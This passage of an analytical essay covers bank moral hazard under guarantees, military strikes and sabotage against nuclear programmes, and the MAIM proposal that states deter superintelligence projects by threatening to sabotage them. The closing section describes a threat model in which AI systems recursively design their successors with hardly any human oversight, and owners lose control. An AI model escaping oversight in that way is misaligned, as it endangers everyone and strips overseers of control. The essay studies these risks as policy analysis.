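| Lenders, depositors or the state | 0 | −55 | −1.10 |
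| Everyone together | +1 | −60 | −0.22 |

The position loses money on average, but the owners gain from it because they can lose only 5 of the 60.

Limited liability alone does not produce this gain. The owners gain only if lenders cannot see the danger or expect someone else to cover the loss. If lenders could see the position and expected no rescue, they would demand about 1.12 extra in every normal year to cover their possible loss of 55. The position earns only 1, so the owners would lose money even in normal years and would not take it. But if lenders see the position and think there is more than a 20% chance that the state will repay them, they charge less, and the owners gain again.

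### Why a good record proves little

The chance that the bank has ten normal years in a row is 0.98^10, or about 82%. During those years it earns more than a careful bank that is otherwise identical, and its accounts show no loss from the position.

An investor who waits for the gambling banks to fail will learn only slowly which banks are safe. Suppose half of the banks with these higher profits earn them safely and the other half hold the hidden position. After ten good years, the chance that a surviving bank is a gambler has fallen only from 50% to 45%, and after 34 years it is still about a third.

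Foster and Young (2008) prove in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a fund manager with no skill can imitate the returns of any skilled manager for a long time by making bets that usually win a little and occasionally lose everything. They also prove that no pay scheme that rewards good results without punishing bad ones can keep such imitators out.

In a simple version, the manager makes a bet each year that multiplies the fund by 1.04 with probability 1/1.04, or about 96%, and otherwise wipes it out, so the average gain is zero. But the manager has a 68% chance (1/1.04^10) of beating the market by 4% every year for ten years. If the fund starts with 100 million and the manager keeps a fifth of the apparent gains, the expected fees over ten years are more than 7 million, all paid by the investors. Investors could uncover the trick by looking at the bets, but a skilled manager may not want to reveal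 a profitable strategy, so an unskilled one can credibly give the same reason for secrecy.

### When German savings banks lost their guarantee

Germany provided an unusually good test of whether real banks exploit such protection. Until 2001 the state guaranteed the debts of savings banks, which belong to local governments and mostly lend to households and small firms. Commercial banks complained that this gave savings banks an unfair advantage. The European Union took the matter to court, and a decision in July 2001 ended the guarantee. New debts lost their cover in stages until July 2005. Because a legal dispute rather than a banking crisis ended the guarantee, its effect is easier to separate from the effects of a crisis.

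*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) followed all 452 savings banks in the national association and 87,702 of their business borrowers from 1996 to 2006. After the decision, the average borrower's score on a measure of financial health rose by 7.5%, mainly because the banks stopped lending to the weakest firms. The average loan shrank by 17.2%. Borrowers also paid 0.46 percentage points more interest, even though they were now safer on average. The banks that had lent to the riskiest firms changed the most.

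The researchers then compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks, using a measure of how far profits would have to fall to wipe out a bank's equity. This distance grew from about 24 to 40 times the usual variation in profits for a typical savings bank, while it shrank from about 71 to 37 times for a typical bank in the other group. A recession in 2002 and 2003 probably explains part of that decline. Some of the firms that the savings banks turned away may have borrowed from other banks instead, in which case part of the risk only moved.

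After the reform, the savings banks' share of lending to companies fell from about 22% to 21%, which gives a rough idea of how much business the guarantee had brought in. This advantage is small, but it may be an underestimate because many old debts were still covered. Savings banks have a legal duty to serve the common good of their communities, so owners interested only in profit might have used the guarantee more aggressively.

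A guarantee can also make a bank more careful, because it lowers borrowing costs and so raises the future profits that the owners would lose if the bank failed. *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* studies the same reform and concludes that savings banks took more risk afterwards, because higher borrowing costs had reduced the value of staying in business. Gropp and colleagues have strong evidence on who received loans, and their comparison with other banks supports it. But the two studies reached opposite conclusions about the same reform, so the size of the effect is less certain than the precise percentages suggest.

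### What banks do when they expect a rescue

Rescues that nobody has promised are harder to study. Banks that get rescued are already in trouble, so they would look riskier than others in a simple comparison even if expecting a rescue had changed nobody's behavior.

Dam and Koetter (2011) address this problem in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, using official records on 3,517 German banks from 1995 to 2006. In an average year, about 8% of the banks were in distress, which means they would not have survived without support. Most of these received new capital from their banking association's insurance fund, and the rest merged with healthier banks. Dam and Koetter first estimate, partly from regional political conditions, how likely each bank was to be rescued if it got into trouble. They then test whether banks that were more likely to be rescued got into trouble more often.

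The published version of *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) reports that raising a bank's expected chance of rescue by two standard deviations, a large but realistic change, raises its yearly probability of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. This conclusion depends on the assumption that regional politics affects rescues but does not directly affect how much risk banks take. That is plausible for most banks, although local politicians might also influence lending by savings banks that their governments control.

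### Bankers with their own money at stake

If moral hazard comes from passing losses to others, bankers who must pay for losses themselves should be more careful. For much of the twentieth century, American investment banks were partnerships whose partners were personally liable for the firm's debts. From the 1970s onward, they switched to limited liability. Diao, Golubov and Pandes (2026), in *Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms' Access to Capital*, compared banks that switched with similar banks that did not. After the switch, banks sold shares for younger and more technology-oriented companies, and the credit rating of their average bond client fell by about one notch. Diao and colleagues found no sign that the banks checked their clients less carefully.

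The banks chose when to switch, so the comparison does not prove that limited liability caused the change. A study of nineteenth-century New England comes closer to an experiment. New laws there protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the law passed, so otherwise similar bankers had different amounts to lose. VoxEU's *Bankers' liability and risk taking* reports that limited liability affected how much risk their banks took.

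The 2008 financial crisis fits this pattern less well. A popular explanation is that bank chiefs collected bonuses in good years and left others to pay for the bad ones. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this explanation on 95 American banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief held shares and options worth about eight times a year's pay. The head of Bear Stearns had more than $1 billion in the firm, and the head of Lehman Brothers had over $900 million. Banks whose chiefs stood to gain or lose more from the share price did worse in the crisis. When this stake was one standard deviation larger, shareholder returns between July 2007 and December 2008 were about 10 percentage points lower. Large cash bonuses and stock options did not predict worse results after accounting for other differences between banks.

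Most chief executives also kept their shares. They lost $31 million each on average, although the median loss was about $5 million. These figures do not subtract the bonuses and share sales of earlier years, which had already made many of them rich. But a chief executive who had foreseen the losses would surely have sold more shares.

Giving a bank's chief executive a large stake in it does not prevent moral hazard, because shareholders can gain at the expense of lenders and taxpayers. In the worked example, a chief executive who acts in shareholders' interests takes the position. But the losses that chief executives suffered suggest that many of them did not see the danger or greatly underestimated it. A careful rival faces nearly the same problem either way, since a bank that overlooks a tail risk competes just like one that knowingly accepts it. The difference matters more for deterrence,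 because people who do not expect a loss will not expect to be penalized for it either.

### Why careful banks joined in

Suppose the careful bank in the example earns 0.5 a year on its equity of 5, a return of 10%. Its rival, with the hidden position, earns 1.5, or 30%. Shareholders who cannot see the tail risk will ask the careful bank's managers why their return is so much lower.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure changes what banks do. In *The Stock Market and Bank Risk-Taking*, Falato and Scharfstein (2025) used confidential risk ratings from bank supervisors to compare banks that went public with banks that had planned to but withdrew for unrelated reasons. The banks that went public took more risk, which improved their short-term results and harmed their long-term ones. The effect was larger at banks whose investors cared more about the short term. In *Bank Risk-Taking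 and the Real Economy*, Falato, Favara and Scharfstein (2026) found that publicly traded banks also relaxed their mortgage standards much more than private banks did during the American housing boom. Diao and colleagues did not see the same changes at investment banks that went public while keeping the same liability rules, so the stock market may affect lending more than it affects the choice of clients for share and bond sales.

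Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that some bank chief executives may have expanded in risky mortgages because they feared losing their jobs if their banks grew too slowly. In the summer of 2007, Charles Prince, then head of Citigroup, said that as long as the music was playing, you had to get up and dance.

Expected rescues give banks another reason to copy each other. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models two banks that can invest in the same industry or in different ones. If only one fails, the other can buy it at a good price, so the government doesn't need to step in. If both fail, no healthy bank is left to buy them, so the government rescues them to avoid a larger loss to the economy.

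Suppose each bank has a 2% chance of failing. If their investments are independent, the chance that both fail together is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. If they make the same investment, it is 1 in 50. The banks still prefer the same investment if being rescued when they fail together is worth more to them than the chance to buy a failed rival cheaply. Joint failure then becomes 50 times as likely, although neither bank is riskier on its own. Acharya and Yorulmazer find that small banks have more reason to copy other banks' investments, since they can rarely afford to buy a large rival. Before the debt crisis of 1982 to 1984, for example, regional American banks followed 24 large banks into lending to developing countries.

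Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, similarly conclude that for banks that fund long-term loans with short-term debt, it is "unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles". These banks are in trouble if lenders suddenly refuse to renew the debt. A central bank can help by cutting interest rates, but this affects the whole economy and does the same harm however many banks need help, so it is worth doing only if many are in trouble. A bank that takes this risk can therefore expect help if the others take it too, but may be left to fail if it takes the risk alone.

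This makes matching more attractive than in the first section's example. A bank that copies its rivals still adds danger, but it also makes a rescue more likely. Each bank can therefore sensibly match the others even if all of them, and the taxpayers, would prefer a rule against the risk.

### Capital, resolution and pay

Capital requirements force owners to put in more of their own money, which helps a bank survive ordinary losses. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks with more capital did better in the crisis. But the requirements do little to discourage a gamble that rarely fails. In the example, doubling the owners' equity from 5 to 10 reduces their average gain only from 0.88 to 0.78. They would refuse the position only if they had at least 49 to lose.

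Capital deters risk-taking much better when losses are frequent. Suppose a position earns 1 unit in 90 years out of 100 and loses 12 units in each of the other ten. Owners with equity of 5 gain 0.4 a year on average, but owners with equity of 10 lose 0.1, so they stay away. Banks may respond by taking risks with rarer and larger losses, or by finding gaps in the rules. Before 2008, many of them promised emergency funding to separate investment vehicles that had almost no equity. Farhi and Tirole report that in January 2007 the short-term debt of the vehicles Citibank managed equaled 77% of the bank's own equity. For ABN Amro, a Dutch bank, the figure was 201%.

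Goodhart and Lastra, in *Equity Finance*, propose making senior managers and other insiders liable for more than they invested. This would have an effect similar to higher capital, but would target the people who make the decisions. It has the same weakness, because few insiders could pay for a loss twelve times as large as their bank's equity.

Resolution rules let an authority take over a failing bank, wipe out its owners' stakes and make some of its lenders bear losses while payments continue. The rules should help mainly before any failure, because lenders who expect to lose money if the bank fails will watch it and charge it for risk. For this to work in the example, lenders would have to see the position and believe that the chance of a rescue was below 20%.

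That is hard to achieve during a general crisis, when governments have the most reason to break their promises. Even letting one bank fail may not help. Hett and Schmidt measured how closely the prices of financial firms' debt reflected each firm's own risk. The link weakened after the rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008 and almost disappeared after Lehman Brothers failed that September. Lenders presumably concluded that the government would not allow another failure of that size. They were largely right, since 54 of the 98 banks in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's full sample received money from the American rescue programme.

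Stricter laws after 2008 did not entirely solve this problem. When interest rates rose in 2022, the banks most exposed to losses reduced their protection against further rises in order to improve short-term profits, according to *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024). Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. The US authorities wiped out its shareholders but protected every depositor, including those with far more than the insured amount.

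Deferring pay seems the weakest of these remedies against tail risk. A banker who must wait five years for a bonus, and loses it if the position fails in the meantime, still has a 90% chance of collecting it. In 2006, the banks that Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied already paid about 40% of their chief executives' annual bonuses in shares, handed over across several years. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, show that postponing bonuses or taking them back after losses cannot stop imitators unless investors can also see what the managers hold. An earlier version of the paper finds that even outright penalties for poor results leave much of the problem in place.

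Measures based on the risk itself are therefore more promising than measures that take effect only after a loss. Farhi and Tirole favor a limit on short-term debt, enforced at least on the banks that governments would be most tempted to rescue. Splitting large banks into smaller ones would not help in their model, because the small banks could all take the same risk. In 2003, the German savings banks' joint support fund announced that banks with riskier loans would have to pay more into it. The banks then reduced their risk further, although some of that reduction may have been a late response to losing the guarantee.

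Supervisors can also act directly against a bank's managers. Dam and Koetter found that such measures, including dismissal, reduced the effect of expected rescues on risk. Fines helped somewhat, but warnings and restrictions on a bank's business did not.

### Private ruin and shared ruin

A careful bank can sometimes win by waiting for its rivals to fail. If 100 banks hold the position from the example and fail independently, about 18 will have failed after ten years, half after 34 years and 87 after a century. The careful bank can take over their customers and perhaps buy their branches cheaply.

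However, this works only if gamblers pay for their losses in full. In a normal year the position adds 1 to an equity of 5, so a bank that reinvests the profit can grow by an extra 20% with only a 2% risk of failure. If lenders or taxpayers cover the rest of the loss, gamblers as a group can outgrow careful banks even though each gambler is likely to fail eventually. If gamblers had to cover the whole loss themselves, they would lose money on average, and careful banks would gradually replace them.

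Being careful would lose this advantage if the bad outcome destroyed every bank, including those that had refused the position. With 100 gamblers, there would be an 87% chance of losing the whole industry in the first year. Even with a single gambler, the careful banks would have the same 82% chance as the gambler of surviving ten years, and they would earn less in every normal year. Their records could be compared only if the catastrophe had not happened, so the gambler would always be found to have done better.

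If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to rescue the banks, collect a fine or take back a bonus. The threat of punishment afterwards would therefore have no force, which limits what liability for AI developers can achieve. Careful competitors can still demand inspections and limits in advance, as bank supervisors do, but they have to stop the dangerous position while it is still making money.

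## Strikes and sabotage against nuclear programmes

Bank supervisors can order a bank to give up a dangerous position, but no state has that authority over another. Governments that feared a rival's nuclear programme have therefore sometimes attacked it. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Malicious software called Stuxnet damaged Iranian equipment around 2010, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

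Such an attack may only cause *delay*, so that the target can still build a bomb but needs more time. *Denial* leaves the target with no feasible route to a bomb. *Deterrence* influences decisions rather than equipment, and it can affect other governments that are watching as well as the target. These effects can conflict, because a strike that sets a government back two years may also convince it that it needs a bomb.

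### When governments attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Attacks were more likely if the two countries had fought before, their foreign policies diverged or the target was very autocratic. The attackers' enmity was high enough that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to hold them back. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states accept serious consequences when they think a rival might use the bomb or become more aggressive once it has one.

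Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, notes in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that governments have struck enemies suspected of working towards a bomb, but not enemies about to get one. The United States considered attacking China's programme during the Cold War but did not. Past strikes, at least those before 2025, are therefore a poor guide to what would happen to an advanced programme in a strong country.

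The results were mixed even against easier targets. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann found that some attacks slowed the target's nuclear programme and others made little difference. With so few cases, the details of each matter more than any average.

### Osirak

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel also argued it had to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing a running reactor could cause a meltdown.

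Iraq never got another reactor of that kind, so the strike closed one route to a bomb. But Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to argue that the attack also set off a secret weapons programme "that did not previously exist". In her account, Iraq wanted the reactor mainly to build expertise it could use later if it acquired a better reactor that no inspectors visited. USC Dornsife quotes her as calling the effort before the strike "both directionless and disorganized". Afterwards Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in +972 Magazine's *Don’t believe Bibi*, put the number of people involved at 5,000. Iraq was almost able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991.

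Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Braut-Hegghammer herself accepts that enrichment was a harder and slower route than plutonium. Iraq was also already at war with Iran in 1981, which gave it a strong reason to want a bomb whatever Israel did. The National Interest's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear* says that many governments came to see the strike more favourably after the invasion of Kuwait.

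Critics reply that Osirak was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons. Inspectors visited the reactor, and France had promised to shut it down if it detected any attempted misuse. If Iraq had diverted material, it would probably have lost its fuel supply, and the bomb effort would have stalled even without an air raid.

The two sides mostly agree about what Iraq did after 1981 but disagree about what it would have done without the strike. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence is the best available, although it draws on accounts from people who worked on the secret bomb, and they have some reason to describe it as a reaction to an attack. The strike probably made Iraq try harder to build a bomb and also made building one more difficult, and nobody can say with much confidence which effect was larger.

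Both sides can have a point. Suppose a government has a 30% chance of deciding to build a bomb and would need five years to do it. A strike doubles the time to ten years, but also doubles the chance that the government decides to build one. Seven years after the strike, the chance that the government has a bomb is zero instead of 30%, but after eleven years it is 60% instead of 30%. The strike is a good idea only if something else stops the programme within those ten years.

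Iraq's nuclear programme ended because Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait, lost the war that followed and had to admit inspectors, who found and dismantled far more than the bombers had known about. The planners of the 1981 raid could not have counted on these events.

### The Syrian reactor

In September 2007, Israel destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American intelligence officials later described it as a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor.

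Of these cases, the strike on Syria came closest to denial. Syria cleared away the ruins, claimed there had never been a reactor and did not retaliate. A commentary, *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025), holds that the strike only delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions. That may be true of the ambitions, but there is no public evidence that Bashar al-Assad's government built another reactor before it fell in December 2024.

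The strike is only partly responsible for Syria's lack of nuclear weapons, because the civil war that began in 2011 would have made a reactor very hard to run. But Islamic State later captured the area. If the reactor had still been there, its fuel could have been seized by a group much harder to deter than Assad.

Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018. Its silence let Assad pretend that nothing important had happened, which probably made retaliation less likely. Secrecy also makes an attack less able to frighten other governments, because a threat works only on people who know about it. But the press soon reported this strike, so Israel got some of both benefits.

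### Stuxnet

Stuxnet became public in 2010. It had damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially taken responsibility, but most researchers and reporters attribute it to them.

Around the start of 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed at Natanz. Fewer than half of the 9,000 were enriching uranium at the time. If 1,000 machines had been out of action for a year, Iran would have lost about six weeks to three months of output, depending on how many of them had been in use. In 2012, the *New York Times* reported that officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years. If that estimate is right, most of the delay must have come from slower expansion, as Iranian engineers looked for the cause of the breakdowns and lost confidence in their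 equipment.

Outside experts were more sceptical. In a 2013 *RUSI Journal* article, Ivanka Barzashka argued that the evidence for a serious setback was weak and that the attack may have helped Iran by making it more careful. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout, and by 2013 the country had about 19,000 centrifuges.

The sabotage cost less than an air raid, killed nobody as far as is known, and did not start a war. But it was hard to repeat, because it depended on Iran not knowing why its machines were failing, and Iran learned why when the software was discovered.

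### How much the June 2025 strikes delayed Iran

By May 2025, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, to around 90%. On 13 June, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. It also killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. About a week later, the United States struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the complex at Isfahan. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects most of the official estimates of the damage, which differ enormously.

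| Source of the estimate | What it describes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked in June 2025 | The programme | Set back "maybe a few months" |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, 29 June | Enriching uranium again | Possible in a "matter of months" |
| Pentagon, 2 July | The programme | Set back one to two years |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | Rebuilding the three sites | "Years" |
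| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, 25 June | The ability to build nuclear weapons | Set back "many years" |
| President Trump | The programme | "Obliterated" |

Some of these statements are compatible. Iran could take years to rebuild three large plants but need only months to enrich uranium somewhere smaller. But the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Israeli commission cannot both be right. The longest estimates came from the governments that had ordered the strikes. The Algemeiner's *Iranian Nuclear Program Degraded by Up to Two Years, Pentagon Says* (2025) reported that a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at "probably closer to two years" but offered no evidence. The leaked assessment was less convenient for its own government, but analysts had produced it within days.

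In May 2026, Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters reported from anonymous sources that, before the June strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. After the strikes, the agencies raised this to between nine months and a year, so by their estimates the strikes added about six months.

The six months are added to the time Iran would need to build a bomb, counted from whenever it decided to do so. By May 2026, almost eleven months had passed and the estimate was still nine months to a year, so either Iran had not started or the agencies could not tell that it had.

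The nuclear agreement of 2015 had a comparable effect. American officials said at the time that it lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The two measures differ, because making the uranium is only part of building a bomb. But the agreement also brought in more inspectors, whereas the strikes drove them out. The agreement was politically weak, and the United States left it in 2018. Iran began breaking its limits the following year.

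### Iran since the strikes

Iran's parliament passed a law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA until Iran received assurances about the safety of its sites and scientists. The agency had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. In November 2026 it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

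The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The fighting lasted more than five weeks before a truce on 7 April, but by early May the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed. Slattery and colleagues say this was because the United States had mostly attacked conventional forces and had few important nuclear targets left that it could easily and safely destroy. Eric Brewer, a former intelligence analyst, told them that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

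Most of it is probably still near Isfahan. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) describes small cylinders, roughly the size of scuba tanks, which people could move without heavy equipment if they could get into the tunnels. American intelligence agencies reportedly think that they can, through one narrow opening. Iran has also been building at a site called Pickaxe Mountain, which may be out of reach of the largest American bombs, according to Vujanovic (2026), in *What is Pickaxe Mountain?*

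The deaths of the scientists may make the delay longer than the official estimate. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". Iran can relearn theory from a textbook more easily than it can replace someone who has spent twenty years learning which designs fail.

Diplomacy has so far not secured the uranium either. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum in June 2026 under which Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium. They soon disagreed about when inspectors could return, and American strikes were continuing in late July. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports an American assessment that the strikes would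 probably not soften Iran's demands. In early December, Trump said that the United States no longer needed an agreement, while Iranian officials threatened to break the American blockade of their ports, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

In November, Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* found no verified evidence that Iran had used the absence of inspectors to move towards a bomb. This is weak reassurance, because inspectors would normally do the verifying. The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reports that Western officials now consider a secret bomb effort more likely than they did before the first strikes.

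### What made some attacks work better

The attackers in 1981 and 2007 each had a known target, a single large building above ground that depended on a foreign supplier and would take years to replace. A centrifuge programme is much harder to destroy, because the uranium it has already produced is easy to hide and because its owner can divide it among several sites and bury them. Iran, for example, built Fordow inside a mountain long before anyone bombed it.

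An attack also tends to leave the attacker knowing less about the target's programme. After Osirak, Iraq hid its work so well that Israel did not attack it again, and the American-led coalition missed much of it in 1991. The strikes on Iran ended the inspections that had shown how much uranium Iran had and where it was kept. An attacker that plans to strike each time the target rebuilds must be able to detect the rebuilding.

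Repetition matters because most of these attacks caused only limited delays. If the target can undo the damage in six months, the attacker has to strike twice a year for as long as the danger lasts. Later strikes will usually achieve less than the first, because the first destroys the easiest targets. Braut-Hegghammer doubts that repeated strikes offer a lasting solution and favours negotiation, since Iraq, Iran and Libya all at some point offered to trade their nuclear capabilities for better relations with the United States.

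Retaliation was tolerable in the earlier cases partly through luck. Iraq was busy fighting Iran, and Syria preferred to deny everything. In June 2025, Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, but it gave warning before attacking the base. It was less restrained in 2026, when it choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz and blocked about a fifth of the world's oil supply. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the fear of retaliation rarely stops attackers, but the retaliation can still do great harm.

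### Whether anyone was deterred

There is little evidence that any government gave up a nuclear programme because Israel bombed Osirak. Syria started its reactor afterwards, and Iran and Libya secretly acquired centrifuges. They may have learned from Osirak to hide their work and, in Iran's case, to bury it. Successful deterrence is hard to detect, however, because a government that quietly decided in 1982 that a reactor was not worth the risk would leave little trace.

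The threat of attack may have worked better at deterring the last step, building a bomb, than the earlier ones. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA think that Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq. It then spent two decades improving its ability to enrich uranium without, as far as they know, deciding to build a bomb. Fear of an attack is a plausible reason for stopping there, though Iran also faced sanctions and has always denied wanting a bomb.

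If so, the June 2025 strikes weakened the threat that had kept Iran from going further. Deterrence needs both a threat and a promise that those who hold back will be left alone. As Davenport notes, neither attacker presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon, and the attack came shortly before a planned round of negotiations. A government that expects to be bombed either way has less reason to stop short of a bomb. The opposing argument is that Iran was already so close to a bomb that waiting for it to decide would have meant waiting too long. That worry was reasonable, with only three to six months between a decision and a bomb, but it makes it very hard for any country in Iran's position to prove that it is holding back.

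### A feared weapon and a feared accident

All of these attacks were meant to keep a weapon from a particular enemy, not to prevent an accident. Israel bombed Osirak to stop Iraq from getting a nuclear weapon, not because it thought the reactor was unsafe. The United States knew that a waste tank at Mayak had exploded, but did not attack the site. This difference has several implications, some of them conflicting, for anyone who wants to stop a reckless competitor from causing a shared catastrophe.

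Delay should be more useful against an accident than against an enemy's bomb. Six extra months do not make the bomb less dangerous unless politics changes in the meantime, but they can give engineers time to make a technology safer. Suppose safety research makes a project 5% less dangerous with every month that passes. A six-month delay then reduces the danger by about 26%. This gain disappears if the owner rushes to make up the lost time and makes the project 36% more dangerous as a result. It could also disappear if the owner moves the work to a hidden site, where outsiders can no longer check the precautions.

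Deterrence also cannot prevent an accident once a project is under way, because the project's owner neither chooses when the accident happens nor wants it to happen. If Iraq had built a bomb, Israel could still have tried to deter Saddam from using it. This difference strengthens the case for acting early. It also means that an attacker must be sure its own attack will not cause the disaster, which is why Israel's argument about striking before the reactor started is relevant here.

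A government that fears accidents may find it easier to reach an agreement than one that fears a weapon. Iran might want a bomb because its enemies fear it, whereas a growth maximizer doesn't want the accident and might accept a safer method if its rivals did too. An insulated principal would not care about the accident. But a government that attacks a dangerous project while running a similar one will look as if it simply wants to win, and its target will have little reason to believe that slowing down would reduce the danger. Israel faced this problem when it bombed Osirak, since it was widely believed to have nuclear weapons of its own. Any plan to sabotage a rival's AI project would have the same central problem.

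## The proposal to deter reckless AI projects by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from the most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI. The paper calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, because a government that threatens a rival's project leaves its own open to attack. This shared exposure partly answers the suspicion Israel faced when it bombed Osirak.

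In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument and answer its critics. They expect other states to fear any project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental work. The project's owners might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or they might keep control and develop weapons that overcome nuclear deterrence, leaving every rival at their mercy. The most dangerous step is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors. This could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one, with hardly any human oversight.

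*Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the threatened response as escalating from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Spying comes before all of these. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose several measures to keep conflict from escalating. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack, let each other verify what data centres are doing, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing a bid for dominance. They would also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.

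The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They also hold it to a lower standard than nuclear deterrence, since it has to work only for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

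### A prediction and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the original paper does not make clear whether it is predicting that states will behave like this or recommending that they should. A commenter who defended the paper under their article conceded the point. On the commenter's reading, the paper predicts that rivals will be frightened of large AI projects and will want to cripple them, and that these projects are easy to watch and cripple. It also recommends that states keep projects vulnerable even when technology makes it easier to hide or protect them.

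Wildeford and Delaney doubt the prediction because AI might improve gradually enough that nobody gets far ahead, or a lagging state might steal the leader's model. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal business, and would consider a missile strike on a data centre outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence services need little excuse to spy on rival laboratories and prepare attacks. They are surely right about that, but it is much harder to persuade a president to order an attack than to prepare one.

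But governments can change their minds about AI quickly. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from opposing all AI regulation to using export controls to stop the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models. This is only weak support for the prediction, because an American company cannot retaliate as a nuclear power can.

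Much of the case for the recommendation depends on the prediction. If states would attack anyway, clear rules about when they will do so make the world safer, but if they would not, encouraging them to prepare creates a new danger.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

A state has to know that a rival's project is dangerous before it can decide to stop it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the things spies can count most easily, such as chips and data centres, are poor measures of progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a model that had cost much less than its American counterparts, partly because of better algorithms. Progress may also come in bursts, at many laboratories at once. A spy who can check a rival's progress can usually steal the work too,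 so the rival has good reason to keep spies out.

Alarms from even a fairly good warning system would often be false. Suppose a rival starts a runaway project in 5% of years. Spies notice 80% of these projects, but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Only about 30% of the alarms are real. If inspections cut false alarms to 1% of those years, about 81% are real. Arnold worries that two governments in this position would each be tempted to strike first, because each knows the other might act on a false alarm.

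Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce it by pushing states towards inspections. But MIRI points out that this is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, yet without inspectors the threatening state cannot tell when to carry out the threat. The threatening state could instead treat a refusal to admit inspectors as the violation, since anyone can see a refusal. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to proposing this when they say that a rival that dismisses demands for transparency has revealed its intentions. However, this would mean threatening a state that may have done nothing dangerous. And as in the race models, a rival that can hide its progress has less reason to hold back.

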